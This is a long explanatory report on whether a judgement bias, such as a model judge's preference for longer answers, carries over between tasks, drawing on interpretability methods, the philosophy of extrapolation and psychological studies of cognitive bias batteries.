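# Whether a bias found in one kind of judgement carries over to other tasks

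## What does it mean for a bias to carry over from one task to another?

A bias carries over when people or machines that show it in one kind of judgement also show it in another. Psychologists who study judgement have long asked whether this happens. The question now matters in practice too, because developers use language models as "model judges" to score or compare pieces of work, often the output of other models, in volumes that human raters could not handle.

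Suppose a school uses a model to judge student essays and finds that it tends to pick the longer of two equally good essays. A mathematics teacher at the school then wants to use the same model to grade proofs. The teacher can't conclude that long proofs will get marks they don't deserve just because the model is the same. A proof can be wrong in a way that an essay cannot, and the teacher wants a mark out of ten, whereas the school asked the model to pick a winner. The answer also depends on what "carry over" means, because people use the term for at least four different claims, and some can be true while others are false.

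### Bias and noise

A bias is a systematic shift in judgements that something irrelevant causes, or a systematic departure from a correct answer. For example, the judge is biased if it adds a point whenever someone pads an essay with empty sentences. Noise is unsystematic scatter in judgements that ought to agree, such as scores of 6, 8 and 7 for the same essay on three runs.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent most of his career on bias and turned to noise late in life, told Evan Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias is the average of error and noise its variability. The two combine in a short equation:

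mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A judge that overshoots the right mark by 1 on one essay and by 3 on another has an average error, or bias, of 2, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. Its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which is 2² + 1². Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but doesn't change the bias.

Kahneman also warned that people use the word "bias" both for an average error and for the mechanism in the mind that produces errors. The mechanism, he told UBS, is "not the same thing as an average error". This report uses separate names for the two because the same average error can occur in two tasks for different reasons. A mechanism is the process in a mind or a model by which the irrelevant feature changes a judgement, and the bias is the resulting change.

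Judges also differ from one another, and authors disagree about whether to call those differences bias or noise. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) writes the bias of judge *i* as βᵢ = β + δᵢ, where β is the bias all judges share and δᵢ is that judge's lasting departure from it. Kahneman counts the δᵢ as noise, since to an organisation they look like disagreement among its staff. Arbuzov counts them as bias because they stay with the judge from one case to the next. Arbuzov's classification is more useful for studying carry-over because it separates a judge's lasting bias, which could carry over to a new task, from variation that arises afresh each time, which could not.

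### Two ways of measuring a bias

*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) compares two ways psychologists measure biases. In the first, they ask questions that have a correct answer. For example, participants are told that a slot machine pays out about one time in ten and that Julie has just won three times in a row, then asked for her chances on the next play. Any answer other than one in ten is wrong, and consistent errors in one direction are a bias. In the second, psychologists change something that should make no difference and check whether responses change. For example, they describe the same decision once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. The difference between the two responses is the framing effect, though neither response is necessarily wrong on its own.

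Both methods have counterparts for model judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the first method. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge that gets 90% of the former and 70% of the latter right would have a length bias of 20 percentage points. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the second method in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They change an answer's surface while keeping its facts and logic fixed, and count a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies this idea to pairs of answers for which the right verdict is a tie. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so a judge that picks the longer answer in 35 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10 and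 neither in 5 would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Bias can also be measured against human preference. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines it as a systematic gap, within some group of cases, between the judge's confidence that an answer is better and the rate at which people prefer it. This definition can disagree sharply with the rewriting test. If human raters reward padding, a judge that copies them perfectly has no bias by the human-preference standard but an obvious one by Xu and colleagues' standard. A researcher who measures length bias one way on essays and another way on proofs may therefore report that it failed to carry over, when the results differ only because the definition changed.

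The proof case also shows why testers need to choose the "irrelevant" feature with care. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs by language models, the instructions told the models to explain each step carefully and skip no computation. A longer proof may well deserve its higher mark under those rules, so a correlation between length and marks is weak evidence of bias. The tester has to add words that contribute nothing to the argument and see whether the mark changes. According to *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), some researchers reserve "verbosity bias" for a preference for extra length without extra content; many others use it interchangeably with "length bias". A judge that marks every essay a point too low, whatever its length, is too strict but has no length bias, and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) analyses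 the two separately for that reason.

### What makes two tasks different

A task type is a kind of judgement defined by its subject matter, its response format, and whether anyone can check the judgement against a correct answer. The school's essays and the teacher's proofs differ in all three.

| Task type | Subject matter | Response format | Correct answer to check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two essays | Prose | Choice between two | No, only the opinion of other readers |
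| Marking one essay | Prose | Score | No, only the opinion of other readers |
| Picking the better of two proofs | Mathematics | Choice between two | Yes, if just one proof is valid |
| Marking one proof | Mathematics | Score | Largely: each step is valid or it is not |
| Estimating the risk of a flood next year | Forecasting | Probability | Only later, and over many forecasts |

If the school's length bias disappeared when the teacher marked proofs, we couldn't tell which of the differences between the tasks was responsible. The rows in between let us change fewer things at a time. For example, if the teacher marks essays instead of comparing them, the format changes but the subject stays the same.

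Most work on model judges uses one of two formats. In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Formally, its output is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its confidence in the answer it sees first, and a value of at least 0.5 counts as a vote for that answer. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. Fujinuma (2025) calls this format direct assessment in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

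Three biases of model judges come up often. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Length bias is a preference for an answer because it is longer. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A strong model's answers may really be better than its rivals', in which case a judge is right to rank them first.

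Some biases exist in only one format. Position bias, in the sense just given, requires two answers, so we can't ask whether it carries over to scoring a single answer until we define what would count as the same bias there. Fujinuma's score range bias requires a numerical scale. It is a change in how well a judge's scores track human scores when the same five-point scale runs from, say, 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, so it can't occur when a judge only picks the better answer.

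Even where a bias makes sense in both formats, it can be large in one and small in the other. Suppose a judge compares two answers by scoring each and subtracting. If it adds a full point to every answer, its scores will be badly off, but the extra point cancels in the subtraction. If it instead adds a tenth of a point to the longer answer, its scores will barely change on a ten-point scale, but that tenth can decide every comparison between equally good answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether judges that give lower scores to texts in low-resource languages are also less likely to choose those texts in a comparison.

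### Four claims under one name

With the terms in place, "the length bias carries over from essays to proofs" can mean any of these:

- *Average carry-over*: across a group of judges, long answers gain an undeserved advantage on average in both tasks.
- *Ranking carry-over*: the judges with the largest bias on essays are also the ones with the largest bias on proofs.
- *Shared parts*: inside a given judge, the same components produce the bias in both tasks.
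- *Joint removal*: a change that removes the bias on essays also removes it on proofs.

All four apply equally to two different biases, such as length bias and position bias, and people run them together there too.

Average carry-over does not imply ranking carry-over. In an invented example, four judges mark essays (task A) and proofs (task B). The numbers are the undeserved points, out of 100, that each judge gives to a padded answer.

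| Judge | Bias in task A | Bias in task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |

Every judge is biased in both tasks, and the mean bias is 3 in each. The judges' distances from the mean are −1, +1, −1 and +1 in task A and −1, −1, +1 and +1 in task B. Multiplying each judge's two distances gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which sum to zero, so the correlation between the tasks is zero. In Arbuzov's notation, the common part β is 3 in both tasks, but a judge's own part δᵢ in one task does not help predict that judge's δᵢ in the other.

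Suppose the teacher picks a judge for proofs from the two that did best on essays, judges 1 and 3. Their biases on proofs are 2 and 4, which average 3, the same as she could expect from a judge picked at random. She should therefore expect some length bias on proofs, and choosing a judge by its essay results doesn't reduce how much she should expect.

Judges can also rank in the same order of bias on two tasks even though their average bias disappears on one of them. Suppose four judges have biases of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on essays and of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on proofs. The correlation is perfect, but the average bias on proofs is zero. Berthet describes a related problem in research on people, where most of what psychologists know about biases comes from comparing groups. A group average can mislead readers into thinking that every individual has the bias and has it to the same extent. Studies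 of individuals are needed to find out whether people who show one bias also tend to show others.

Neither of the claims about outward behaviour shows what happens inside a judge. A model might favour long essays because length goes with a fluent style, and long proofs because they contain more of the phrases found in good proofs. The shift would then appear in both tasks, but through different mechanisms. To test whether different biases share parts inside language models, researchers have to examine the models' internals.

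Joint removal is the easiest of the four to misread, because the result depends on how the bias is removed. A common remedy for position bias is to show each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts. As Arbuzov notes, this cancels position bias but leaves length bias untouched, since the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The remedy adjusts the verdicts from outside the model, so it would have this result even if one component produced both biases. Conversely, an instruction to disregard length might remove length bias from judgements of both essays and proofs even if a separate component caused it in each. Unless a remedy acts on the components themselves, then, whether it removes two biases together is only weak evidence of whether they share components.

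### Looking inside a model judge

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" to mean the list that the model holds at one layer for one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a mechanism as the organisation of activations, and of the transformations that act on them, which together produce a particular behaviour.

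A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies. One simple way to find a direction is to take the difference between the activations when the property is present and when it is absent. Anthropic used this method to find *persona vectors* for character traits such as flattery.

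Here is the same recipe applied to padding, using invented activations of two numbers instead of the thousands in real ones. If padded essays average (3, 1) and plain ones average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups. How far a new essay's activations lie in the direction of that difference indicates how padded the essay is, to the extent that the activations register padding.

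Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Xu and colleagues write this as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at some layer, v is the direction and α sets how much of it is added. A positive α should make a plain essay score as if it were padded, and a negative α should return a padded essay to its plain score. In the toy example, subtracting (2, 0) moves a padded essay from (4, 5) to (2, 5), and the later layers use the new value. If the score changes as predicted, the direction has a causal influence on the verdict and is more than a by-product of padding.

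Successful steering is limited evidence of how a model produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the model's only representation of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that steering may suppress the visible behaviour while the underlying computation continues. This is one more reason to distinguish biases that can be removed together from biases that share parts of the model.

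Patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with that part's activation on another prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and records the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere.

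For the essay judge, the two prompts would be a padded essay and its plain version. The experimenter copies activations from the plain run into the padded run, one part of the model at a time, and notes which copies lower the inflated score. To test for shared parts, she repeats the search with a padded and a plain proof and compares the two sets of parts.

A researcher who has mapped the components behind length bias on essays has to repeat the patching on proofs to learn whether the same components are involved. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to produce it. The guide also describes backup components, which normally do nothing but become active when an experimenter disrupts the usual ones. They seem to make up for only part of the loss, so the original component usually still shows up in the results,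 but its effect looks weaker than it would without a backup. Two tasks could therefore appear to rely on a component to different degrees when the real difference is that one of them has a better backup.

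## Why should a shared mechanism matter?

A patching result on essays doesn't establish how the same judge handles proofs, so a researcher who finds a bias in one task needs a reason to expect it in another. Philosophers of science call this the problem of extrapolation. Most of their examples come from medicine and social policy, where researchers try a drug on rats, or a programme in one region, and want to know what it will do elsewhere. Below, the "source" is the case studied and the "target" is the case the conclusion is about.

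### Simple induction

The simplest approach is to assume that what happened in the source will also happen in the target unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. By this rule, a judge with a length bias of 16 points on essays should have the same bias on proofs.

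*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a case where this reasoning failed. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave young children extra food and taught their mothers about nutrition, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably respond to food in much the same way in both places. But in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the women's side of the household, and food meant for mothers and children often went to the rest of the family.

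Steel also objects to the rule in principle, according to *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book. If extrapolation is acceptable whenever nobody knows of a relevant difference, it is easiest to justify where people know least. Someone who has never looked at proofs has no reason to think they differ from essays. When a researcher does know of a difference, simple induction provides no way to predict what will happen instead.

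A defender could restrict the rule to similar cases, but would still need to know which similarities affect the bias. Essays and proofs are alike in some ways and different in others, and counting the similarities doesn't settle which ones matter. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review of research on animals, describes one answer, that a good analogy rests on relations between features rather than on a list of separate features. To know a mechanism is to know such relations. If length sways a judge because the judge can't check the content, what matters about a new task is whether the judge can check the content there.

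### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

According to *Models and mechanisms*, a better method has to work even when source and target differ in ways that matter, and it has to work with limited information about the target. In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. She then compares source and target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ in ways that would change the outcome.

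Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in stored food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experiments on mice did not find the same effect. People who eat contaminated food also get more liver cancer, but many of them carry hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. All three first convert it into the same substance. Mice then neutralise that substance very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans.

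The comparison is most informative at a late stage that every effect must pass through, which Steel calls a bottleneck. Here the bottleneck could be DNA damage. If the poison damages DNA in human cells as it does in rats, no earlier difference between the species has stopped it, and the researcher does not need to examine the earlier stages.

Steel also uses this to answer a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that the mechanism is the same in humans, a researcher has to study humans. But if she learns the whole mechanism in humans, she no longer needs the rats. Steel replies that she can learn enough from a few well-chosen stages of the mechanism.

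Howick and colleagues don't think he avoids the problem. They argue that the rodent studies were redundant because the evidence on both stages of aflatoxin processing came partly from human material. That seems too strong. By their own account, one of the key human studies tested blood samples in a laboratory and did not measure cancer. It couldn't show on its own that the damage leads to tumours, which the rat studies did show.

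Their objection to bottlenecks is harder to answer. A researcher may believe that every effect passes through one stage when some effects bypass it. Suppose padding raises essay marks by making an essay look thorough. A tester finds that padding does not strengthen the activations that track thoroughness when the judge reads proofs, and concludes that padding does not affect the marks of proofs. Padding could still raise the marks of faulty proofs by making the faulty step harder to notice.

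Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, gives the example of contraceptive pills, which raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes clots. The overall effect depends on which route is stronger. Weinberger recommends estimating how much of an effect passes through a particular route, which researchers can sometimes do without identifying all the others. If that route works equally well in the target, the researcher has grounds for more confidence, though not certainty, that the effect will carry over.

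Another problem, raised by Khosrowi (2019) in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, is that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. In the aflatoxin case, the task was to explain cancers in people who had already eaten the poison. A charity that has never handed out mosquito nets in a region has no data on whether people there will hang them over beds or fish with them. Likewise, if a model judge has never marked a proof, there are no marks to analyse. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. Someone testing a model judge could check whether padding in proofs changes the relevant activations before asking the judge for any marks.

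### The transport formula

Even if two tasks share a mechanism, the bias can be larger in one than in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for adjusting a result from one population to another:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Applied to length bias, the symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the treatment: whether the tester has padded the answer.
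- *y* is the outcome: whether the judge picks that answer.
- *z* is a feature of the item that can change the size of the effect: here, whether the judge can check the answer.
- do(x) means that the tester sets x herself instead of comparing answers that already differ in length.
- P is a probability in the source and P\* is a probability in the target.
- Σ_z means that the terms are added up over every value of z.

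The tester takes the win rate for each kind of item from the source and weights it by how common that kind is in the target.

In an invented example, a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, and an unpadded answer wins 50% of the time. Padding one answer raises its win rate by 20 points, to 70%, where the judge can't check the answer, and by 4 points, to 54%, where the judge can. In the source task, the judge can't check 75% of the items, so the padded answer wins 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 54 = 66% of the time, a bias of 16 points. In the target task, the judge can't check 25% of the items, so the formula gives 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 54 = 58%, a bias of 8 points, whereas simple induction would have given 16.

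The formula holds if padding has the same effect on each kind of item in both tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim state this condition with a variable S, which stands for everything that differs between the two populations. Once the tester has set x and knows z, learning S must give no further information about y. She must also be able to observe the feature z, and the treatment must not alter it. In practice, she also needs source data on every kind of item that appears in the target.

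The forecast can go badly wrong if the effects within the groups change as well:

| Task | Effect where judge cannot check | Effect where judge can check | Share it cannot check | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20 | 4 | 75% | 16 |
| Target, same effects | 20 | 4 | 25% | 8 |
| Target, larger effects | 28 | 12 | 25% | 16 |
| Target, smaller effects | 4 | −4 | 25% | −2 |

With the larger effects, the overall bias is 16 points in both tasks, so simple induction gives the right number by coincidence. A tester who saw only these totals might conclude that nothing had changed, even though both effects had grown and the mix of items had hidden the growth. With the smaller effects, padding slightly hurts an answer overall.

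Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, and the example has all three. The share of items that the judge can't check describes how a variable is distributed. The 20 and the 4 are parameters, which measure the strength of each effect. Whether length influences the verdict at all depends on the mechanism's structure. Reweighting corrects only for differences in distribution. To justify keeping the 20 and the 4, the tester needs evidence that the mechanism works the same way in both tasks, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

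The formula can also fail when z is only a stand-in for the feature that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim use the example of a treatment whose effect depends on age, in a study that recorded language skill instead. People with the same language skill may differ in age from one city to another, and so respond differently. Suppose a tester can't tell which answers the judge can check, and instead records whether each answer is a number. In the source, the judge can check 90% of numerical answers, so padding adds 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 points to them on average. The target has harder problems and the judge can check only 40%, so padding adds 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 13.6 points. The effect on numerical answers more than doubles, even though the judge works the same way in both.

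If padding itself makes answers harder to check, the tester has to weight by the mix of items after padding, P\*(z | do(x)). Suppose padding raised the share of target items that the judge can't check from 25% to 40%, and the win rates stayed at 70% for those items and 54% for the rest. The padded answer would then win 60.4% of the time, and the bias would be about 10 points instead of 8.

The tester may not be able to tell from data on x, y and z alone which of these situations applies. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two causal accounts that call for different formulas. To choose the right formula, the tester has to know how the differences between the populations arise.

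### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether two tasks share a mechanism depends partly on how broadly someone describes the mechanism. "Something irrelevant changes the verdict" fits almost every bias in every task, so it is too vague to help predict bias in judging proofs. "Extra adjectives raise the marks of five-paragraph history essays" doesn't help either, because it applies only to those essays.

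Weinberger illustrates this problem with the nutrition programmes. "Educate the mother" worked in Tamil Nadu and failed in Bangladesh. A more general principle, "educate the person in power", would have meant educating the mother-in-law in Bangladesh. But "educate the person who supervises the child" is just as general and also fits the success in Tamil Nadu, yet it would have meant educating someone else in Bangladesh. Nobody could have chosen between the two principles from the Tamil Nadu results alone.

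The length example suggests a rough standard, which is that a description should include every feature that changes the size of the effect and leave out the rest. "Length sways this judge" leaves out checkability and leads to a forecast of 16 points. Adding "mainly where it cannot check the answer" lowers the forecast to 8.

The source data may not be enough to apply this standard. If every item that the judge can't check is about literature and every item that it can check is about arithmetic, the data fit two descriptions equally well: length might matter more where the judge can't check, or more where the subject is literature. For a hard proof that the judge can't check, the first description suggests a bias of 20 points, while the second suggests 4 if proofs behave like arithmetic. The tester needs literature questions that the judge can check, or mathematics questions that it can't,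 to tell the two apart.

The name of a bias usually describes an outcome but not the mechanism behind it. "Anchoring", for example, means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may start from the number and adjust too little. The number may bring to mind facts that fit it. Or it may change what counts as "large" on the response scale, without changing what people believe about what they are judging. If the last explanation is right, the effect should weaken when people answer on a different scale. If the number brings facts to mind, it could also affect answers to other questions about the same subject. Finding anchoring in two tasks may therefore give no reason to expect it in a third.

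*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes a similar point about the hypothesis that stress impairs memory. If no mechanism is specified, a researcher can explain worse memory as overload and better memory as sharper focus, so almost any result seems to fit. The claim that anchoring carries over to risk estimates has the same weakness until someone specifies the process and what evidence would show that it is absent.

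### Testing without knowing the mechanism

Some researchers think extrapolation can sometimes do without mechanisms. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's method the best analysis so far but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Reasoning from mechanisms can also mislead, and in one medical case only a direct test exposed the mistake. Irregular heartbeats can precede sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. But Howick and colleagues report that in a trial of heart attack patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or abnormal heart rhythms, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo.

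In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that psychologists often test one task with a handful of materials and then draw conclusions about a general concept such as memory. Their statistics usually account for differences between participants but treat the task and materials as if they were the only ones of interest. The margin of error is therefore too small for the general claim. Yarkoni urged researchers either to narrow their claims or to vary tasks and materials and measure how much the effect changes.

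Suppose a judge's length bias varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points. A tester who runs 10,000 items from one task will measure the bias on that task very precisely, but that bias may still be 6 points or more from the average across tasks. If she tests nine randomly chosen tasks instead, she can estimate that average with a standard error of about 6/√9 = 2 points, without knowing why the bias varies.

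The worry is old, and *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* finds similar complaints in an earlier crisis in social psychology. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) object to Yarkoni's diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis*. They argue that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, and that such a concept is more than its measurements. Braver and Braver (2022), in *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis*, share Yarkoni's concern but not his pessimism, and favour gradual improvements and meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

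Lakens and colleagues' first point also applies to model judges, since there is no complete list of "judging tasks" to sample from at random. It matters less for a school that knows which ten kinds of work its judge will mark, because the school can test those ten and make no claim about judging in general. Adding padding to a few hundred proofs and running the judge again is also far cheaper than a medical trial, so a direct test will often make extrapolation unnecessary.

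Testers still need to extrapolate when they can't test the target task directly. Users may give a judge kinds of work that its testers never anticipated, and nobody can check a forecast of next year's floods against the outcome today. The average across tasks is a limited guide in these cases, because tasks differ. In the nine-task example, the tester knows the average to within about 2 points, but her forecast for a tenth task has a typical error of √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 points. Testing more tasks can't reduce that error below 6 points.

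Knowing why a judge's bias differs between tasks can help a tester forecast it on a new one. Suppose the bias has been measured on nine tasks and varies between them with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the share of items that the judge can't check explains three quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 3 points. A tester who knows that share for a tenth task could then forecast its bias about twice as accurately, provided that checkability affects the bias there as it did in the other nine.

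## Do people who show one bias also show others?

People with a large bias on one task tend to have larger biases on others, but this link, the ranking carry-over discussed earlier, is usually too weak to predict much about how a particular person will do. Psychologists disagree about how much of this weakness is real and how much is due to poor measurement. Researchers test for the link by giving the same people a set of tasks, called a battery, and correlating the scores.

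A battery of bias tests needs a score for each person, which many classic experiments don't provide. In a typical framing experiment, one group reads about gains and another about losses, so no one gives two answers to compare. Showing everyone both versions solves this, but people who recognise the second version tend to repeat their first answer, which makes the bias look smaller (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015, *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*). Researchers therefore place the two versions far apart in the questionnaire, or even present them a week apart.

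### Factor analysis

A battery of 17 tasks yields 136 correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for them. A task's "loading" on a factor measures how closely the task follows it. If two tasks have only one factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it, so loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.3. In the best-known example, intelligence testing, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and a single general factor summarises much of the pattern. If biases were like this, some people would be generally more biased than others. Several factors would be needed if biases formed separate clusters instead.

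Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep, and the usual criteria can give different answers. For one of Aczel and colleagues' questionnaires, three criteria suggested one, six and seven factors, and the team settled on four. Finding a factor also doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. If every question in a battery required long division, the answers would produce a strong factor, but it would reflect skill at division.

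### One factor or several?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West did much of the early work, starting in the 1990s. Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of decision-making*, summarise one of their main results, which is that students with high scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, were much less likely to commit the conjunction fallacy or the base rate fallacy. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, for example that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The base rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging whether a particular case is an example of it. If ability protects people from both errors, the errors should tend to occur in the same people.

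In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published a battery of tests for "decision-making competence" in adults. It tests, among other things, whether people resist framing, ignore money already spent, judge their own knowledge accurately and apply decision rules correctly. People who scored better reported fewer of the bad experiences that tend to follow poor decisions. Ceschi and colleagues cite the battery as evidence that one factor can reasonably account for differences between people, but Berthet counts it among the studies in which at least two factors emerged. The battery is also an imperfect test of whether biases go together, because only three of the six tasks in its usual form measure biases in the ordinary sense, according to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023), a review of 108 studies.

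Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, tested whether the general factor would still appear with a wider choice of tasks. One factor described the original six tasks reasonably well, but two factors fitted better when they added four bias tasks, so the single factor had depended partly on which tasks were included. They called one of the two factors "mindware gaps", meaning missing knowledge such as the rules of probability, and the other "contaminated mindware", meaning acquired beliefs that distort reasoning.

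Ceschi and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. They collected 119 biases from six published classifications, chose 17 that covered the main groups, and tested 289 students at an Italian university in two sessions of about an hour each. They used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and kept three components:

- *Mindware gaps* included the conjunction fallacy, the base rate fallacy and the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely.
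- *Valuation biases* included giving weight to money already spent and overvaluing one's own possessions. Undue optimism and thinking oneself better than average were at the opposite end.
- *Anchoring and adjustment* included anchoring, framing and letting the type of shop affect how much one would pay for the same drink.

The three components were not significantly correlated with each other. Within the second component, students who showed more of one bias sometimes showed less of another. For example, those who gave more weight to past spending tended to be less optimistic about themselves. Adding the biases together into an overall "bias score" would hide this pattern.

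The three components explained 32.1% of the variation in scores, but any three components of 17 unrelated tasks would explain 3/17, or about 18%, and the three largest in a sample of this size would explain somewhat more by chance. Ceschi and colleagues also used the same 289 students to find the three groups and to confirm them, so the good fit of the confirmatory model is weak evidence that another sample would produce the same groups.

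### Numeracy and reflection as common causes

The most favourable recent result for a general factor comes from *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, by Erceg, Galić and Bubić. A one-factor solution was best in both of their studies, but the factor explained only a modest part of the differences between people. It correlated most strongly with numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities) and actively open-minded thinking (willingness to look for evidence against one's own view). Erceg and colleagues concluded that bias tasks have very little in common, and that numeracy and actively open-minded thinking largely account for what the tasks share.

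This offers a simple explanation for ranking carry-over. Someone who doesn't know how to combine probabilities will get many probability questions wrong, whatever mental shortcut each question was designed to expose. The same people can therefore make errors on two tasks even if different shortcuts produce those errors. Teaching probability might reduce both errors, but would probably do less for a bias that doesn't depend on calculation.

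Psychologists often measure a related trait with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, people with higher scores on a seven-question version made more choices that agreed with a simple form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Scores on this version also had a correlation of 0.62 with scores on an intelligence test, so intelligence may partly explain a link between reflection and fewer biases.

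Being reflective and open-minded doesn't seem to protect people from every bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from myside bias, here a tendency to believe claims that suit one's own side. Reflective and open-minded people were better at telling true from false, and a single factor accounted for the link, but neither trait was associated with myside bias. A test of reflection might therefore help predict who will believe false headlines in general, but not who will favour headlines that suit their own party.

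### Two versions of the same bias

Aczel and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether different tests of the same bias are interchangeable. In their first study, 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, answered one of two questionnaires covering the same 13 biases. Every question had a business setting and a 25% chance of being guessed correctly, but the wording differed between the two questionnaires. In one question on the gambler's fallacy, a property broker who normally closes 60% of deals has just failed nine times in a row. Participants had to say how likely the tenth deal was to succeed, and the correct answer was still 60%.

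The wording made a large difference. On the anchoring question, 49% answered correctly in one version and 76% in the other; on the conjunction fallacy, the figures were 32% and 8%. The biases also grouped differently. Anchoring had a factor of its own in the first questionnaire but shared one with base rate neglect in the second. Base rate neglect correlated with cognitive reflection at 0.23 in one version and about zero in the other.

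The rewriting might have spoiled the questions, so Aczel and colleagues ran a second study with questions that other researchers had already used to test for the same biases. They took three questions for each of seven biases and divided them among three questionnaires, which 527 English speakers answered online. One of the biases was insensitivity to sample size, the failure to see that small samples give more extreme results. Between 17% and 28% of people answered correctly on two of the questions about it, compared with 82% on the third. Base rate neglect was again associated with different biases in each questionnaire.

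Some of the differences may come from the scoring. In the slot-machine question about Julie's three wins in a row, the correct answer is one in ten, and someone who commits the gambler's fallacy would give a lower answer. Someone who gives a higher answer believes in a winning streak, which is nearly the opposite mistake. Aczel and colleagues point out that researchers have scored both as the gambler's fallacy. Two people can therefore get the same bias score for opposite reasons, and no later analysis of the scores can separate them.

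However, different people answered each version, so the study can't show whether someone who fails one version would also fail another. Large differences in difficulty don't show this either, since the same people may do best on an easy and a hard arithmetic test even if the average scores are very different. The changes in the factors are better evidence that the versions measure different things, but with one question per bias and roughly 176 people per questionnaire in the second study, factors can also change by chance.

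### How noise hides a correlation

The strongest objection to the view that biases have little in common is that researchers have measured them badly. A single yes-or-no question is a poor measure of a lasting trait, since people guess, misread or lose concentration. These errors make two biases look less related than they are.

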